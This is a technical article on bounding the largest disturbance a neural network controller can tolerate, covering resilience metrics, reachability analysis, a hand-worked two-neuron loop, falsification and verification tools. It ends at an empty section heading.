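# Largest certifiable disturbance and parameter ranges for neural network controllers

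## The true safety limit and the two numbers that enclose it

A neural network controller is a trained neural network that repeatedly takes in a physical system's state, such as position and speed, and outputs a command, such as a steering angle. Engineers usually train and test it on a mathematical model or in a simulator. Real wind, friction, mass and motors differ from the model, so a controller that always stays in the safe region in simulation may leave it in practice. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, give the example of a simulated car that has to drive between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit. The trained controller succeeded under the simulator's default settings. After they changed two settings that determine how strongly steering and speed commands act on the car,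 it drove erratically and crossed a boundary.

The true safety limit is how far conditions can depart from the model before the controller becomes unsafe. For most neural network controllers, nobody can compute it exactly. Existing methods instead give a disturbance size for which safety has been proved and a larger one for which someone has found an unsafe run, and the true limit lies between them.

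### The closed loop

The physical system under control is the plant. In discrete time, two equations describe the plant and its controller:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k), p)

u(k) = π(x(k))

Here x(k) is the state at step k, u(k) is the command, w(k) is a disturbance and p is a parameter. The function f is the model of the plant, and π is the neural network controller, whose weights are fixed after training. The plant and the controller form a closed loop, in which the command changes the state and the new state determines the next command.

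A safety question needs a starting set, the states in which a run may begin; an unsafe set, the states it must not enter; and a horizon N, the number of steps considered. The closed loop is safe if no run from the starting set enters the unsafe set within N steps, for any allowed disturbances and parameter values.

A disturbance, such as a gust of wind, can change at every step, while a parameter, such as the mass of a loaded vehicle, is not known exactly but stays constant for the whole run. The safe range can be much smaller for a disturbance than for a parameter. Take a closed loop with a single state, x(k+1) = −x(k) + w(k), which starts at 0 and becomes unsafe when |x| exceeds 1. If w is constant, the state alternates between w and 0, so every constant up to 1 in size is safe. If w can change, a disturbance of size ε that flips its sign at every step drives the state to ε, then −2ε, then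 3ε. After ten steps the state has size 10ε, so any ε above 0.1 makes the loop unsafe by then. An analyst who models an unknown constant as a disturbance still obtains a valid guarantee, because a constant is one of the sequences that a disturbance can follow, but the guaranteed range may be ten times too small, as in this example.

### The largest tolerated disturbance

One can measure the size of disturbances by choosing a basic set of them and multiplying everything in it by a number ε. In *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024) use a box in which each component of the disturbance lies between −ε and ε. Other shapes work too if the sets are nested, meaning that a larger ε allows every disturbance that a smaller one does. Schulze Darup, Schaich and Cannon (2016) point out in *How scaling of the disturbance set affects robust positively invariant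 sets* that the sets are nested whenever the basic set is convex and contains zero. If it doesn't contain zero, they may not be nested. For example, multiplying the interval from 1 to 2 by three gives the interval from 3 to 6, which no longer contains 1, so a controller might cope with the larger scale but not the smaller one.

Saoud and colleagues define the resilience of a system, for a starting state x and a specification ψ, as

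g(x) = sup { ε ≥ 0 : every run from x with disturbances of size at most ε satisfies ψ }

if the undisturbed run satisfies ψ, and as 0 if it does not. The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that no member of the set exceeds. The specification is a requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always stay in region A" or "reach region B within ten steps". The true limit ε* is this quantity for the specification "stay out of the unsafe set for N steps", with the requirement that it hold for every starting state and every allowed parameter value.

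The definition covers systems without a free control input. A closed loop with a fixed neural network controller is such a system, because the state alone determines the control input. *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) extends the metric to controllers still being designed, where the search for the largest ε also covers the controller's parameters.

A resilience of 0 can mean either that the system fails without any disturbance, or that it succeeds undisturbed but the slightest disturbance can break it. Saoud and colleagues therefore also give a signed version, in which the resilience of a system that fails undisturbed is minus the largest disturbance size at which every run still fails.

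One could equally ask for the smallest disturbance that breaks the loop, and the answer would be the same number. Since the sets are nested, a safe disturbance size makes every smaller size safe, and a breaking size makes every larger size breaking. The safe sizes therefore fill an unbroken stretch upwards from 0, and the breaking sizes fill everything above it. The upper end of the one stretch is the lower end of the other:

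sup { ε : every run is safe } = inf { ε : some run is unsafe }

Here "inf", the infimum, is the largest number that no member of the set falls below. Saoud and colleagues use this second form for some of their computations, though the two cases in their printed formula appear to be swapped.

The true limit ε* may or may not itself be safe. Suppose that a disturbance w moves the state directly to x = w. If only states with x > 1 are unsafe, a disturbance of size 1 is safe but every larger size breaks the loop, so there is no smallest breaking size. If x = 1 is also unsafe, size 1 breaks the loop. The true limit is 1 in both cases. Saoud and colleagues prove that the limit itself is safe when the dynamics are continuous and the specification is closed, which means that a sequence of satisfying runs cannot converge to a violating one. The usual neural networks are continuous functions, so if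 the plant is also continuous and the safe region includes its boundary, the loop tolerates a disturbance of size ε*.

### Combined specifications

Saoud and colleagues show that the resilience of a specification "ψ₁ and ψ₂" is the smaller of the resiliences of ψ₁ and ψ₂, because a disturbance size is acceptable only if both parts hold under it. Safety over a horizon of N steps has this form, since the state must be safe at step 1, at step 2, and so on up to step N. The limit for the whole horizon is therefore the smallest of the limits for the individual steps.

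For "ψ₁ or ψ₂" the resilience is at least the larger of the two values, and it can be larger than both. In their example a system starts at (1, 0.5) and, without disturbance, moves in one step to (2.5, 2). One target is the square with the first coordinate between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2. The other is the square directly above it, with the second coordinate between 2 and 3. The point (2.5, 2) is on their common edge, so an arbitrarily small disturbance can push the state out of either square, and each target alone has resilience 0. But a state that leaves one square across that edge lands in the other, so the requirement "reach one square or the other" has resilience 0.5, the distance from the point to the nearest outer edge of the two squares combined.

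This matters for obstacle avoidance, where avoiding an obstacle often means passing to its left or to its right. An analyst who computes a limit for each side separately and keeps the larger one has a valid lower bound. That bound may be far too low, because different disturbances may send the vehicle safely past different sides.

### Why a failed proof does not show danger

The reachable set at step k contains every state the closed loop can be in at that step, over all starting states, disturbances and parameters. If the reachable sets up to the horizon never touch the unsafe set, the loop is safe. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that computing these sets exactly is intractable for nonlinear systems with neural network controllers. Tools instead compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that provably contains the reachable set.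 For example, the verifier α,β-CROWN can enclose all possible next states in a box and use that box as the starting set for the following step, building a tube around all possible runs (Li, Zhong and colleagues, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, 2026).

If the over-approximation does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does the smaller reachable set inside it, and the proof is complete. However, the over-approximation can overlap the unsafe set even when the reachable set does not. Suppose the reachable states form the diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The smallest upright box around that line is the unit square, which includes the corner (1, 0). If the unsafe set is a small region at that corner, the box overlaps it and the proof fails, although no run comes near it. The error can also grow from step to step, because the next computation starts from the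 whole square instead of the line.

A verifier therefore needs more than two possible results. α,β-CROWN returns "verified" if it finds a proof, "falsified" if it finds a concrete counterexample, and "unknown" if it runs out of time first. An "unknown" result does not indicate that the controller is unsafe. A tool is called conservative when it fails to prove true safety claims because its over-approximations are too large.

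### The enclosing chain

The certified limit is the largest disturbance size at which a given tool, with given settings, has proved the closed loop safe. Every size with a proof is a safe size, and ε* is at least as large as any safe size. The smallest breaking disturbance is the smallest size for which someone has found a concrete unsafe run. The search for such a run, usually with simulation and optimisation, is falsification. Every size with an unsafe run is a breaking size, and ε* is at most as large as any breaking size. Together:

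certified limit ≤ ε* ≤ smallest breaking disturbance

The two numbers enclose ε* even if the tool is imprecise or the search is incomplete. An imprecise tool gives a low certified limit and an incomplete search gives a high breaking disturbance, but the limit is still no higher than ε* and the disturbance no lower. The certified limit also holds if the tool failed at some smaller size, because the proof at the larger size covers the smaller one.

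A cruise-control example from Saoud and colleagues illustrates the chain with numbers, although the system contains no neural network. A vehicle of 1,370 kg starts at 15 m/s, and after four steps its speed must be between 14.6 and 14.9 m/s, with further limits on its distance from the car ahead. Replacing the nonlinear dynamics with linear bounds gave a tolerated disturbance of 0.0042. For the same vehicle and requirement, a solver that used the nonlinear equations directly gave 0.0121, so the lower figure was due to the method rather than any fragility of the vehicle.

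The published constants are also enough to calculate an upper bound by hand. Without disturbance, the speed falls to about 14.663 m/s after four steps. A disturbance that reduces the speed by a further 0.017 m/s at each step, equivalent to a constant extra resistance of 23 newtons, brings the final speed to about 14.597 m/s, just below the permitted range. The true limit therefore satisfies 0.0121 ≤ ε* ≤ 0.017.

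The two numbers enclose the true limit only if both belong to the same problem. In *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems*, Das, Monir and colleagues (2026) study an autonomous car that has to avoid a fire truck at an intersection. They compute that the car tolerates disturbances of up to 2.0871 m/s in its speed, and they show a simulated collision at 3 m/s. The first number comes from a linearised model of the vehicles and the second from simulation, so we can conclude that the limit lies between them only as far as the two models agree.

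Comparing the two numbers can also reveal an error, because a breaking disturbance should never be smaller than a certified limit. Saoud and colleagues used random sampling to estimate, with 99% confidence, that a small DC motor could tolerate disturbances up to 0.0485 and still reach its target region. When they simulated 1,000 runs with random disturbances up to that size, some missed the target. Each such run proves that the true limit is no higher than 0.0485, so the number is a statistical estimate and not a certified limit.

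Das and colleagues present 0.2089 as a guaranteed disturbance limit for a similar motor, whose current must stay at or above zero for 20 seconds. With the constants they print, the current starts at 0.4, and its rate of change is −2 times the current, plus the disturbance and a very small coupling term. A constant disturbance of −0.2 pulls the current towards −0.1, and it turns negative after about 0.8 seconds. Since this disturbance is smaller in size than 0.2089, that value cannot be a certified limit for the constants as printed.

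For stable linear systems with a bounded safe region and an unlimited horizon, Schulze Darup and colleagues prove that a unique critical scale exists and give an algorithm that bounds it from below and above to any desired precision. Their proof relies on the fact that, in a linear system that starts at rest, doubling all disturbances doubles the reachable set. The critical scale is therefore the factor by which one fixed set can grow before it leaves the safe region. A neural network's output is not proportional to its input, so the reachable set can change shape as ε grows, and no single computation covers every ε.

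Another kind of upper bound applies to every controller. In *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025) derive formulas for disturbance sizes at which no controller, including a neural network, can keep a linear plant in its safe region. Such a bound requires no simulation of the network, but it may lie far above the network's own limit. Some methods also approach ε* from above using sets instead of single runs. They compute inner approximations, which contain only states that the loop can actually reach.

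### Tolerance and the robustness of one trajectory

Temporal logic has an older measure, robustness, that is easy to confuse with ε*. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) defines the robustness of a signal, meaning one recorded or simulated trajectory, as its distance from the nearest signal that violates the specification. If a value has to stay above 3 and is currently 5, the robustness at that moment is 2. The robustness of "always" is the smallest value over time, that of "eventually" is the largest, and that of "and" is the smaller of the values for its two parts. A negative value means the trajectory violates the specification.

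Robustness measures how far the finished trajectory could shift without violating the specification, while the true limit measures how strong a disturbance the system could tolerate as it runs. The dynamics may amplify or dampen that disturbance. In another example from Saoud and colleagues, a linear system with two states has to arrive, after exactly three steps, in a square where both coordinates lie between −3.5 and 2.5. From the starting state (−4, 6), the undisturbed run arrives at (−3.184, 0.112), so its robustness is 0.316, the distance to the nearest edge. But the disturbances of the three steps add up, and in the worst case they move the first coordinate by 2.71 times the maximum size of a single disturbance. The system therefore tolerates disturbances of up to 0.316 / 2.71, or about 0.117, at each step.

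Two loops with equal robustness can have very different limits. The loop x(k+1) = −x(k) + w(k) from above and the loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k) both stay at 0 without disturbances, so with an unsafe region beyond |x| = 1, both have robustness 1. Over ten steps, the first tolerates disturbances up to 0.1, while the second tolerates up to about 0.5 because the effect of each disturbance halves at every step.

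The two measures can be used together. Fainekos and Pappas observe that if disturbances never move a trajectory by more than δ, and the undisturbed trajectory has robustness greater than δ, then every disturbed trajectory also satisfies the specification. This can prove safety, but δ has to come from an analysis of the dynamics. A single disturbed run with negative robustness violates the specification and so gives an upper bound on ε*. A run with positive robustness does not, by itself, show that other runs are safe.

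### What the limit depends on

A value of ε* is meaningful only for the problem for which it was computed. It depends on the starting set because the worst starting state determines ε*. In the three-step example, Saoud and colleagues consider all starting states in the square where both coordinates lie between −4 and 6. The tolerated disturbance is 0.1166 from the corner (−4, 6), 0.1203 from (6, 6) and 0.1380 from (6, −4). For (−4, −4) they print 0.417, but their matrices give 0.1417. The limit for the whole square is therefore 0.1166. They prove that checking the corners is enough for a linear system with a convex specification, meaning that if two runs satisfy the specification, so does any weighted average of them. With a neural network in the loop, the worst starting state may lie anywhere in the square.

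A longer horizon can only lower the limit or leave it unchanged, since it adds requirements. In the loop x(k+1) = −x(k) + w(k), the limit for N steps is 1/N, which is 0.1 for ten steps, 0.01 for a hundred, and zero for an infinite horizon. A limit certified for a two-second manoeuvre therefore gives no guarantee for the third second. Trodden and colleagues define a separate critical scale for each number of steps. Enlarging the unsafe set or adding a condition to the specification also can only lower the limit or leave it unchanged.

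The safety limit for the same physical system depends on the norm, the rule that turns a disturbance with several components into one size. Suppose a disturbance has two components whose sum may not exceed 1. If each component can be as large as ε, the limit on ε is 0.5. If ε instead bounds the square root of the sum of their squares, the limit is about 0.71, because the two components can no longer both reach ε at once.

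The limit also depends on the units used to scale each uncertainty. In the cruise-control example, the single figure 0.0121 represents an uncertainty of about 0.012 m/s in the speed of the car ahead and, at the same time, 16.6 newtons in the forces on the vehicle. Someone who expects strong winds but a very steady lead-car speed would want to scale the two differently and would get a different limit for the same vehicle.

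## A small control loop worked by hand

A loop with one state variable and a network of two neurons is small enough that a pocket calculator gives its true limit, the certified limits of several analyses and the results of a falsifier. Take the plant

x(k+1) = x(k) + N(x(k)) + w(k), with |w(k)| ≤ ε

and the network

N(x) = ReLU(−x/2) − ReLU(x/2)

The rectified linear unit, ReLU(y) = max(0, y), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. At x = 0.6 the two neurons return 0 and 0.3, so N(x) = −0.3. At x = −0.6 they return 0.3 and 0, so N(x) = 0.3. In general N(x) = −x/2, so the controller moves the state halfway back to zero at every step. Trained networks rarely reduce to such a simple formula, but here it gives the exact answer, which we can compare with the results of methods that treat the two ReLUs as they would treat thousands.

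A run may start at any x with |x| ≤ 0.1, and it is safe if |x| ≤ 1 at each of the next four steps. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) studies larger loops of the same kind, with a linear plant, a neural network controller and bounded noise at every step.

Every set below is an interval from −r to r, so its radius r is enough to describe it. An analysis is a rule for computing the radius at the next step from the radius at the current one. We start with a radius of 0.1, apply the rule four times and look for the largest ε that keeps the radius at or below 1. Near that ε, the radius grows at every step, so we only need to check it after the fourth.

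### The exact limit

Since N(x) = −x/2, the state before the disturbance is x/2. The worst case is a state at the edge of the interval with a full push outwards, so the next radius is r/2 + ε. Over four steps the radius becomes

0.05 + ε, then 0.025 + 1.5ε, then 0.0125 + 1.75ε, then 0.00625 + 1.875ε

The last expression equals 1 when ε = 0.99375 / 1.875 = 0.530, which is the true limit ε*. A disturbance size of 0.530 is safe because a state of exactly 1 still counts as safe. A longer horizon would lower the limit only a little, because the radius approaches 2ε and the loop therefore stays safe for disturbances up to 0.5 over any number of steps.

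### Plain intervals

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If x lies between −r and r, the input of each neuron lies between −r/2 and r/2, and its output lies between 0 and r/2. The difference of the two outputs then lies between −r/2 and r/2, which is the true range of the network's output, so the bounds are exact so far.

Interval arithmetic loses precision when it adds this range to the range of x. The sum runs from −1.5r to 1.5r, so the next radius is 1.5r + ε. The sum could reach 1.5r only if the controller output +r/2 at x = r, but it outputs +r/2 only at x = −r. Interval arithmetic does not account for both ranges depending on the same x. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this dependency problem with the expression 2x − x. For x between 0 and 1, its true range is 0 to 1,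 but interval arithmetic gives −1 to 2.

After four steps the radius is 0.50625 + 8.125ε, so the certified limit is about 0.061. A tool would have to round down to 0.060, since at 0.061 the computed radius is 1.002. The true limit is almost nine times as large.

The limit would be better with no controller at all. If N(x) were always 0, the radius would grow by ε per step and the limit would be 0.225. Plain interval analysis therefore makes a helpful controller appear harmful. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, describe this as treating the controller as an adversary. They work through a two-state linear system that is stable without control and add a controller to make it converge faster. An analysis that uses only the controller's output range cannot prove that the state stays inside any box around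 the origin, even though keeping the relation between state and command is enough to prove this for every box whose half-widths have a ratio between 1/2 and 5/2.

The error also compounds. Every undisturbed run shrinks towards zero, but even with ε = 0 the radius computed with plain intervals passes 1 at the sixth step, because 0.1 × 1.5⁶ ≈ 1.14. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, observed similar compounding on a mechanical benchmark with four state variables and a network of 300 neurons. When they passed only the network's output range to the plant, the computed sets became too large for the analysis to continue after two control steps. When they replaced the network with a polynomial of the state plus an error bound, the analysis continued beyond 20 steps.

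### Splitting the set at zero

A common remedy is to cut the interval into pieces, analyse each one and combine the results. Suppose we cut at zero. For x between 0 and r, the first neuron returns 0 and the second returns a value between 0 and r/2, so N(x) lies between −r/2 and 0. Adding the range of x gives −r/2 to r. The negative half gives the mirror image, −r to r/2. Together the two ranges cover −r to r, and adding the disturbance makes the next radius r + ε.

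If we split the state interval at zero before every step, the radius after four steps is 0.1 + 4ε and the certified limit on ε is 0.225, the same as without a controller. The split lets the analysis establish that the controller never pushes outwards, but not how strongly it pushes inwards at the edge. The highest value, r, comes from combining a state of r with a command of 0, which the controller gives only at x = 0.

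Finer cuts help further. With n equal pieces on each side of zero, the worst piece runs from r − r/n to r, and the next radius is (1/2 + 1/(2n))r + ε. Two pieces per side give 0.75r + ε and a limit of 0.354, and ten pieces per side give 0.491. As n grows, the limit approaches 0.530. Wang and colleagues prove that repeatedly bisecting the input range brings the computed output range of any network with finitely many layers as close to the true range as desired. Twenty intervals take little computation for one state variable, but twenty per variable make 64 million boxes for six variables.

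### A linear relaxation

Another remedy is to keep the state x in the formula by using a linear relaxation, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines so that the bounds on the network's output are still functions of x. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) gives the lines used in CROWN, the method that the verifier α,β-CROWN builds on. If the input y of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line joins the two ends of the curve and has slope u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin and may have any slope from 0 to 1.

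In this loop l = −r/2 and u = r/2, so the upper line has slope 1/2. Let the lower line have slope 1/2 too. Then

y/2 ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ y/2 + r/4

Putting in y = −x/2 for the first neuron and y = x/2 for the second, and subtracting, gives

−x/2 − r/4 ≤ N(x) ≤ −x/2 + r/4

The term −x/2 is the controller's true behaviour, and r/4 is the error of the relaxation. Adding x gives x/2 ± r/4, whose largest value is 0.75r, at x = r. The next radius is therefore 0.75r + ε. After four steps the radius is 0.0316 + 2.734ε, and the largest certified ε is 0.354.

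The analysis replaces the result with a new interval, or box, after every step. This loses nothing when there is only one state variable. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) avoids the boxes by joining all time steps into one graph and passing linear bounds through the whole graph. For this loop, that method would also give 0.354.

Changing the slope changes the answer. With a lower slope of a, the next radius is (1 − a/2)r + ε. A slope of 0 gives r + ε, no better than the cut at zero, and a slope of 1 gives r/2 + ε, which is exact. Fast-Lin, an earlier method that Zhang and colleagues treat as a special case of CROWN, gives the upper and lower lines the same slope and certifies 0.354. Their own rule sets the lower slope to 1 if u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise. Here u equals |l|, so both neurons get a slope of 1, which certifies 0.530.

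That success depends on the symmetry. Suppose runs start between −0.1 and 0.09 instead. The rule now gives slope 1 to one neuron and slope 0 to the other, so only the longer side of the interval is halved before the disturbance is added. Which side is longer changes from step to step, and the certified limit drops to 0.325, even though every run from this smaller set is also a run from the original one. Akinwande and colleagues describe how some verifiers search for good slopes with gradient methods. In the symmetric loop, that search would lead to slope 1.

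Cutting at x = 0 and keeping x in the formula together also give a limit of 0.530. Both neurons switch at x = 0, so the network is a single straight line on each side of the cut, and the relaxation has no error.

Everett and colleagues compared these approaches on a double integrator, a plant whose state is a position and a speed and whose command is an acceleration. The fastest method that analysed network and plant separately took 0.023 seconds and had an over-approximation error of 654,556. A linear relaxation that analysed them together took 0.017 seconds and reduced the error to 1,590. Splitting the starting set into 16 parts reduced the error to 34 but took 0.263 seconds.

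### Bisection

For this loop we can solve for the certified limit directly, because the computed radius is a simple formula in ε. With a larger network, the bounding lines also change with ε, so Zhang and colleagues search for the limit by testing one value after another. Bisection does this by repeatedly halving an interval. For the relaxation with slope 1/2, size 0 passes and size 1 fails, so bisection next tests the midpoint, 0.5.

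| ε tested | Computed radius after four steps | Result | Limit now between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.399 | fails | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.715 | passes | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 1.057 | fails | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | 0.886 | passes | 0.3125 and 0.375 |
| 0.34375 | 0.972 | passes | 0.34375 and 0.375 |
| 0.359375 | 1.014 | fails | 0.34375 and 0.359375 |
| 0.3515625 | 0.993 | passes | 0.3515625 and 0.359375 |

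After seven tests, the certified limit is 0.3515625, the largest size that passed. Further tests could raise it to 0.354 at most. The loop is also safe at the three sizes that failed, because they are all below 0.530. The upper end of the search interval, 0.359375, is therefore a bound on what this relaxation can prove, not on ε*.

### Two falsifiers

Two simple falsifiers both start at x = 0.1 and raise ε until a run leaves the safe region. One applies +ε at every step. The other alternates between +ε and −ε, starting with +ε.

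Under the constant push, the state after four steps is 0.00625 + 1.875ε, which equals the exact radius. The state therefore exceeds 1 as soon as ε exceeds 0.530, and together with the exact analysis this shows that 0.530 is the true limit. At ε = 0.54, for example, the state moves from 0.1 to 0.59, 0.835, 0.958 and 1.019.

The alternating push of the same size takes the state to 0.59, −0.245, 0.418 and −0.331, with each push undoing part of the one before. The state is farthest from zero at the first step, where it equals 0.05 + ε, so it exceeds 1 only when ε is above 0.95. Someone using only this falsifier would see no failure at ε = 0.9, which is far beyond the true limit.

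The worst disturbance for this loop keeps the same sign because the state does. In the earlier loop x(k+1) = −x(k) + w(k), the state changes sign at every step, so the worst disturbance alternates with it. An alternating disturbance made that loop fail at a tenth of the size that a constant one needed.

Random pushes would do poorly in both cases. If each of the four pushes is drawn uniformly from −0.55 to 0.55, a run from x = 0.1 becomes unsafe about once in 230,000 tries, because all the later pushes must be close to full size and in the same direction.

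Practical falsifiers also restrict the input patterns they try. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) considers only inputs that stay constant between equally spaced times. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. The search sets the throttle at seven points over 50 seconds and interpolates between them. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds, while full throttle at all seven gives 120.2 and breaks the requirement.

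### A wide gap from either side

The gap is the distance between the certified limit and the smallest breaking disturbance. The table gives it for each combination of analysis and falsifier.

| Analysis | Next radius | Certified limit | Gap to constant push (breaks above 0.530) | Gap to alternating push (breaks above 0.950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 1.5r + ε | 0.061 | 0.469 | 0.889 |
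| Intervals, split at zero | r + ε | 0.225 | 0.305 | 0.725 |
| Linear relaxation, slope 1/2 | 0.75r + ε | 0.354 | 0.176 | 0.596 |
| Exact | 0.5r + ε | 0.530 | 0 | 0.420 |

Plain intervals with the constant push leave a gap of 0.469, and the exact analysis with the alternating push leaves a similar gap of 0.420, but for the opposite reason. The true limit is at the top of the first gap, which only a better proof can narrow, and at the bottom of the second, which only further simulation can narrow. The linear relaxation with the alternating push leaves a gap of 0.596, of which 0.176 comes from the relaxation and 0.420 from the falsifier.

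## How a reachability tool decides one disturbance size

In the two-neuron loop, the certified limit came from a simple formula in ε. Larger networks and nonlinear plants have no such formula, so a reachability tool answers one verification query at a time. Each query fixes the plant, the network, the starting set, the unsafe set, the horizon and a single value of ε. The tool then checks whether every run with disturbances up to size ε is safe.

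### One round of the computation

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical problem from an annual competition for verification tools. A car follows another car that suddenly brakes, and a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the following car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. For five seconds, the distance between the cars must not fall below 10 metres plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. The cars start 79 to 100 metres apart, when the required distance is about 52 metres.

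A tool works through the five seconds in 50 rounds, one for each command. It begins a round with a set that contains every state the loop can be in at that moment, and encloses the network's output over this set. A verifier such as CROWN supplies two linear functions that satisfy

C₁x + d₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ C₂x + d₂

for every state x in the set. The bounds hold only there, so the tool has to compute new ones as the set moves.

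The tool then propagates the plant over the 0.1 seconds during which the command stays constant. It encloses all solutions of the differential equations over that time, for every state in the set and every command within the bounds. The enclosure has to cover the time between commands because the car could come too close and drop back again before the next command.

Finally, the tool checks whether the smallest distance in the enclosure is at least as large as the largest required distance. If it is, the round passes, and the set at the end of the 0.1 seconds becomes the starting set for the next round. The proof is complete when all 50 rounds pass.

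Some benchmarks require the system to reach a target, which means the whole enclosure has to lie inside the target. In one of them, simulations show a small vehicle arriving only at the very end of the ten-second run. The tool JuliaReach therefore checks the enclosure at exactly ten seconds, since the enclosure for the last short time interval would be larger and harder to fit inside the target.

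### Where the disturbance enters

In each round of a discrete-time model with an additive disturbance, the tool computes the next set without the disturbance and then widens it by ε. This widening is the "+ ε" in the formulas for the two-neuron loop.

In continuous time the disturbance acts throughout the control period, so it has to appear in the differential equation. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) does this for a simulated vehicle whose speed changes at the rate u + w, where u is the network's command and w can take any value in an interval. If w lies between −ε and ε, the range of possible speeds grows by 0.25ε on each side during one control period of 0.25 seconds. The disturbance also shifts the vehicle's position by up to 0.03ε, which would be left out if the tool only widened the speed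 range at the end of the period. The result covers every disturbance that stays within the interval, even one that changes several times between two commands.

The cruise-control benchmark has no disturbance, but an analyst could model wind gusts the same way, by adding w to the equation for the following car's speed.

To handle an unknown constant p, such as a vehicle's mass, the analyst adds p to the state as a variable whose rate of change is zero, and adds its range to the starting set. Whether this helps depends on how the tool stores sets. If w(k) in the earlier loop x(k+1) = −x(k) + w(k) is a constant p, a tool that stores only the ranges of x and p combines the lowest x with the highest p at every step, as if p could change, so over ten steps it certifies a limit of only 0.1. A tool that stores x as a formula in p computes x as p, then −p + p = 0, then p again, so it certifies the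 true limit of 1.

### Four ways to store a set

The shape of the stored set can change the certified limit by a factor of several, even without a neural network. Suppose a plant rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees about the origin at every step, and a disturbance then moves each coordinate by up to ε. The state starts at the origin, and both coordinates must stay between −1 and 1 for eight steps. In the worst case, the disturbances push a coordinate 9.66ε from zero, so the true limit on ε is about 0.1035. A tool that stores boxes with sides parallel to the axes has to draw a new box around the rotated one at every step, which makes it √2 times as wide. After eight steps the box extends to 36.2ε, so the tool certifies ε only up to 0.0276. A tool whose shapes can rotate with the state avoids this loss, which is called the wrapping effect.

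The *immrax* toolbox (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024) encloses the plant's state in a box, storing a lower and an upper bound for each state variable. It replaces a plant that has n state variables with an embedding system, a set of differential equations for the 2n bounds. One simulation of this system encloses all runs of the plant. The disturbance enters the equations as the fixed bounds −ε and ε.

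To find how fast an upper bound must rise, the method looks only at states where the variable is at that bound, since a run can cross the bound only from there. These states form one face of the box, and the network's commands usually vary less over a face than over the whole box. In the previous section, using the controller's full output range proved nothing about the two-state linear system. By bounding the commands on each face separately, Jafarpour and colleagues show that this system's state stays inside boxes whose half-widths have a ratio between 1/2 and 5/4. Substituting the controller's formula into the plant gives the wider range reported in that section, up to 5/2.

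For nonlinear plants, the substitution also needs bounds on the plant's derivatives. On a bicycle model, the substitution gave tighter sets than the face-by-face method over short horizons but became less accurate over longer ones. Jafarpour and colleagues attribute this loss of accuracy to looser derivative bounds.

Boxes take little computation but are subject to the wrapping effect. For most of its entries in the 2026 competition, immrax used a newer method that stores polytopes, shapes with flat sides that may slope in any direction. The 2024 version did not account for rounding errors, so a query that passes by a tiny margin is not strictly a proof.

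**CROWN-Reach** extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops and stores sets as Taylor models. A Taylor model expresses each state variable as a polynomial in the starting values plus an error interval. The polynomial maps each starting state to a later state, so it can represent rotated and curved sets. CROWN-Reach substitutes the polynomial into the linear bounds on the network, which expresses the command as a polynomial in the same starting values plus an error interval and so preserves the dependence between state and command.

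The error interval contains whatever the polynomial cannot express, including the distance between the two linear bounds on the network and the terms above the polynomial's highest degree. For example, if a vehicle's heading lies between 2.1 and 2.11 radians and the model replaces its cosine with a straight line, the error is at most about 0.0000064. A range ten times as wide makes the error about a hundred times as large. The error intervals do not depend on the starting state, so the tool has to treat them like boxes, and they can grow from round to round.

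Higher degrees reduce the error but make the polynomials longer. A degree-three polynomial has up to 35 terms with four variables and up to 455 with twelve.

A tool can treat a constant disturbance as one more variable in the polynomial. A disturbance that changes over time would need a new variable in every round, so the tool may have to include it in the error interval instead.

**CORA**, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope consists of a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. For example, the diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which an upright box could enclose only by including the whole unit square, is a zonotope with centre (0.5, 0.5) and the single vector (0.5, 0.5). Zonotopes are convex, so they cannot represent a curve exactly. The points (a, a²) with a between −1 and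 1 form a parabola, and any convex set that contains it also contains (0, 1), which is well away from the curve. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the factors, so it can represent the parabola exactly.

CORA passes such a set through the network layer by layer, replacing each neuron's curve with a simpler function and an error term. It can refine these approximations automatically if the result is too loose. Each error term adds a vector to the set, as does the disturbance in each round, so the sets take more and more memory to store. A tool can limit this growth by merging vectors, but this makes the enclosure looser.

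JuliaReach analyses the plant with Taylor models and the network with ordinary zonotopes. It must therefore enclose the current Taylor model in a zonotope before analysing the network, and any curvature in the set adds width to the enclosure. The zonotope method bounds a ReLU between two parallel lines. On the two-neuron loop, this gives a certified limit of 0.354, the same as the linear relaxation with slope 1/2.

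### Splitting the starting set

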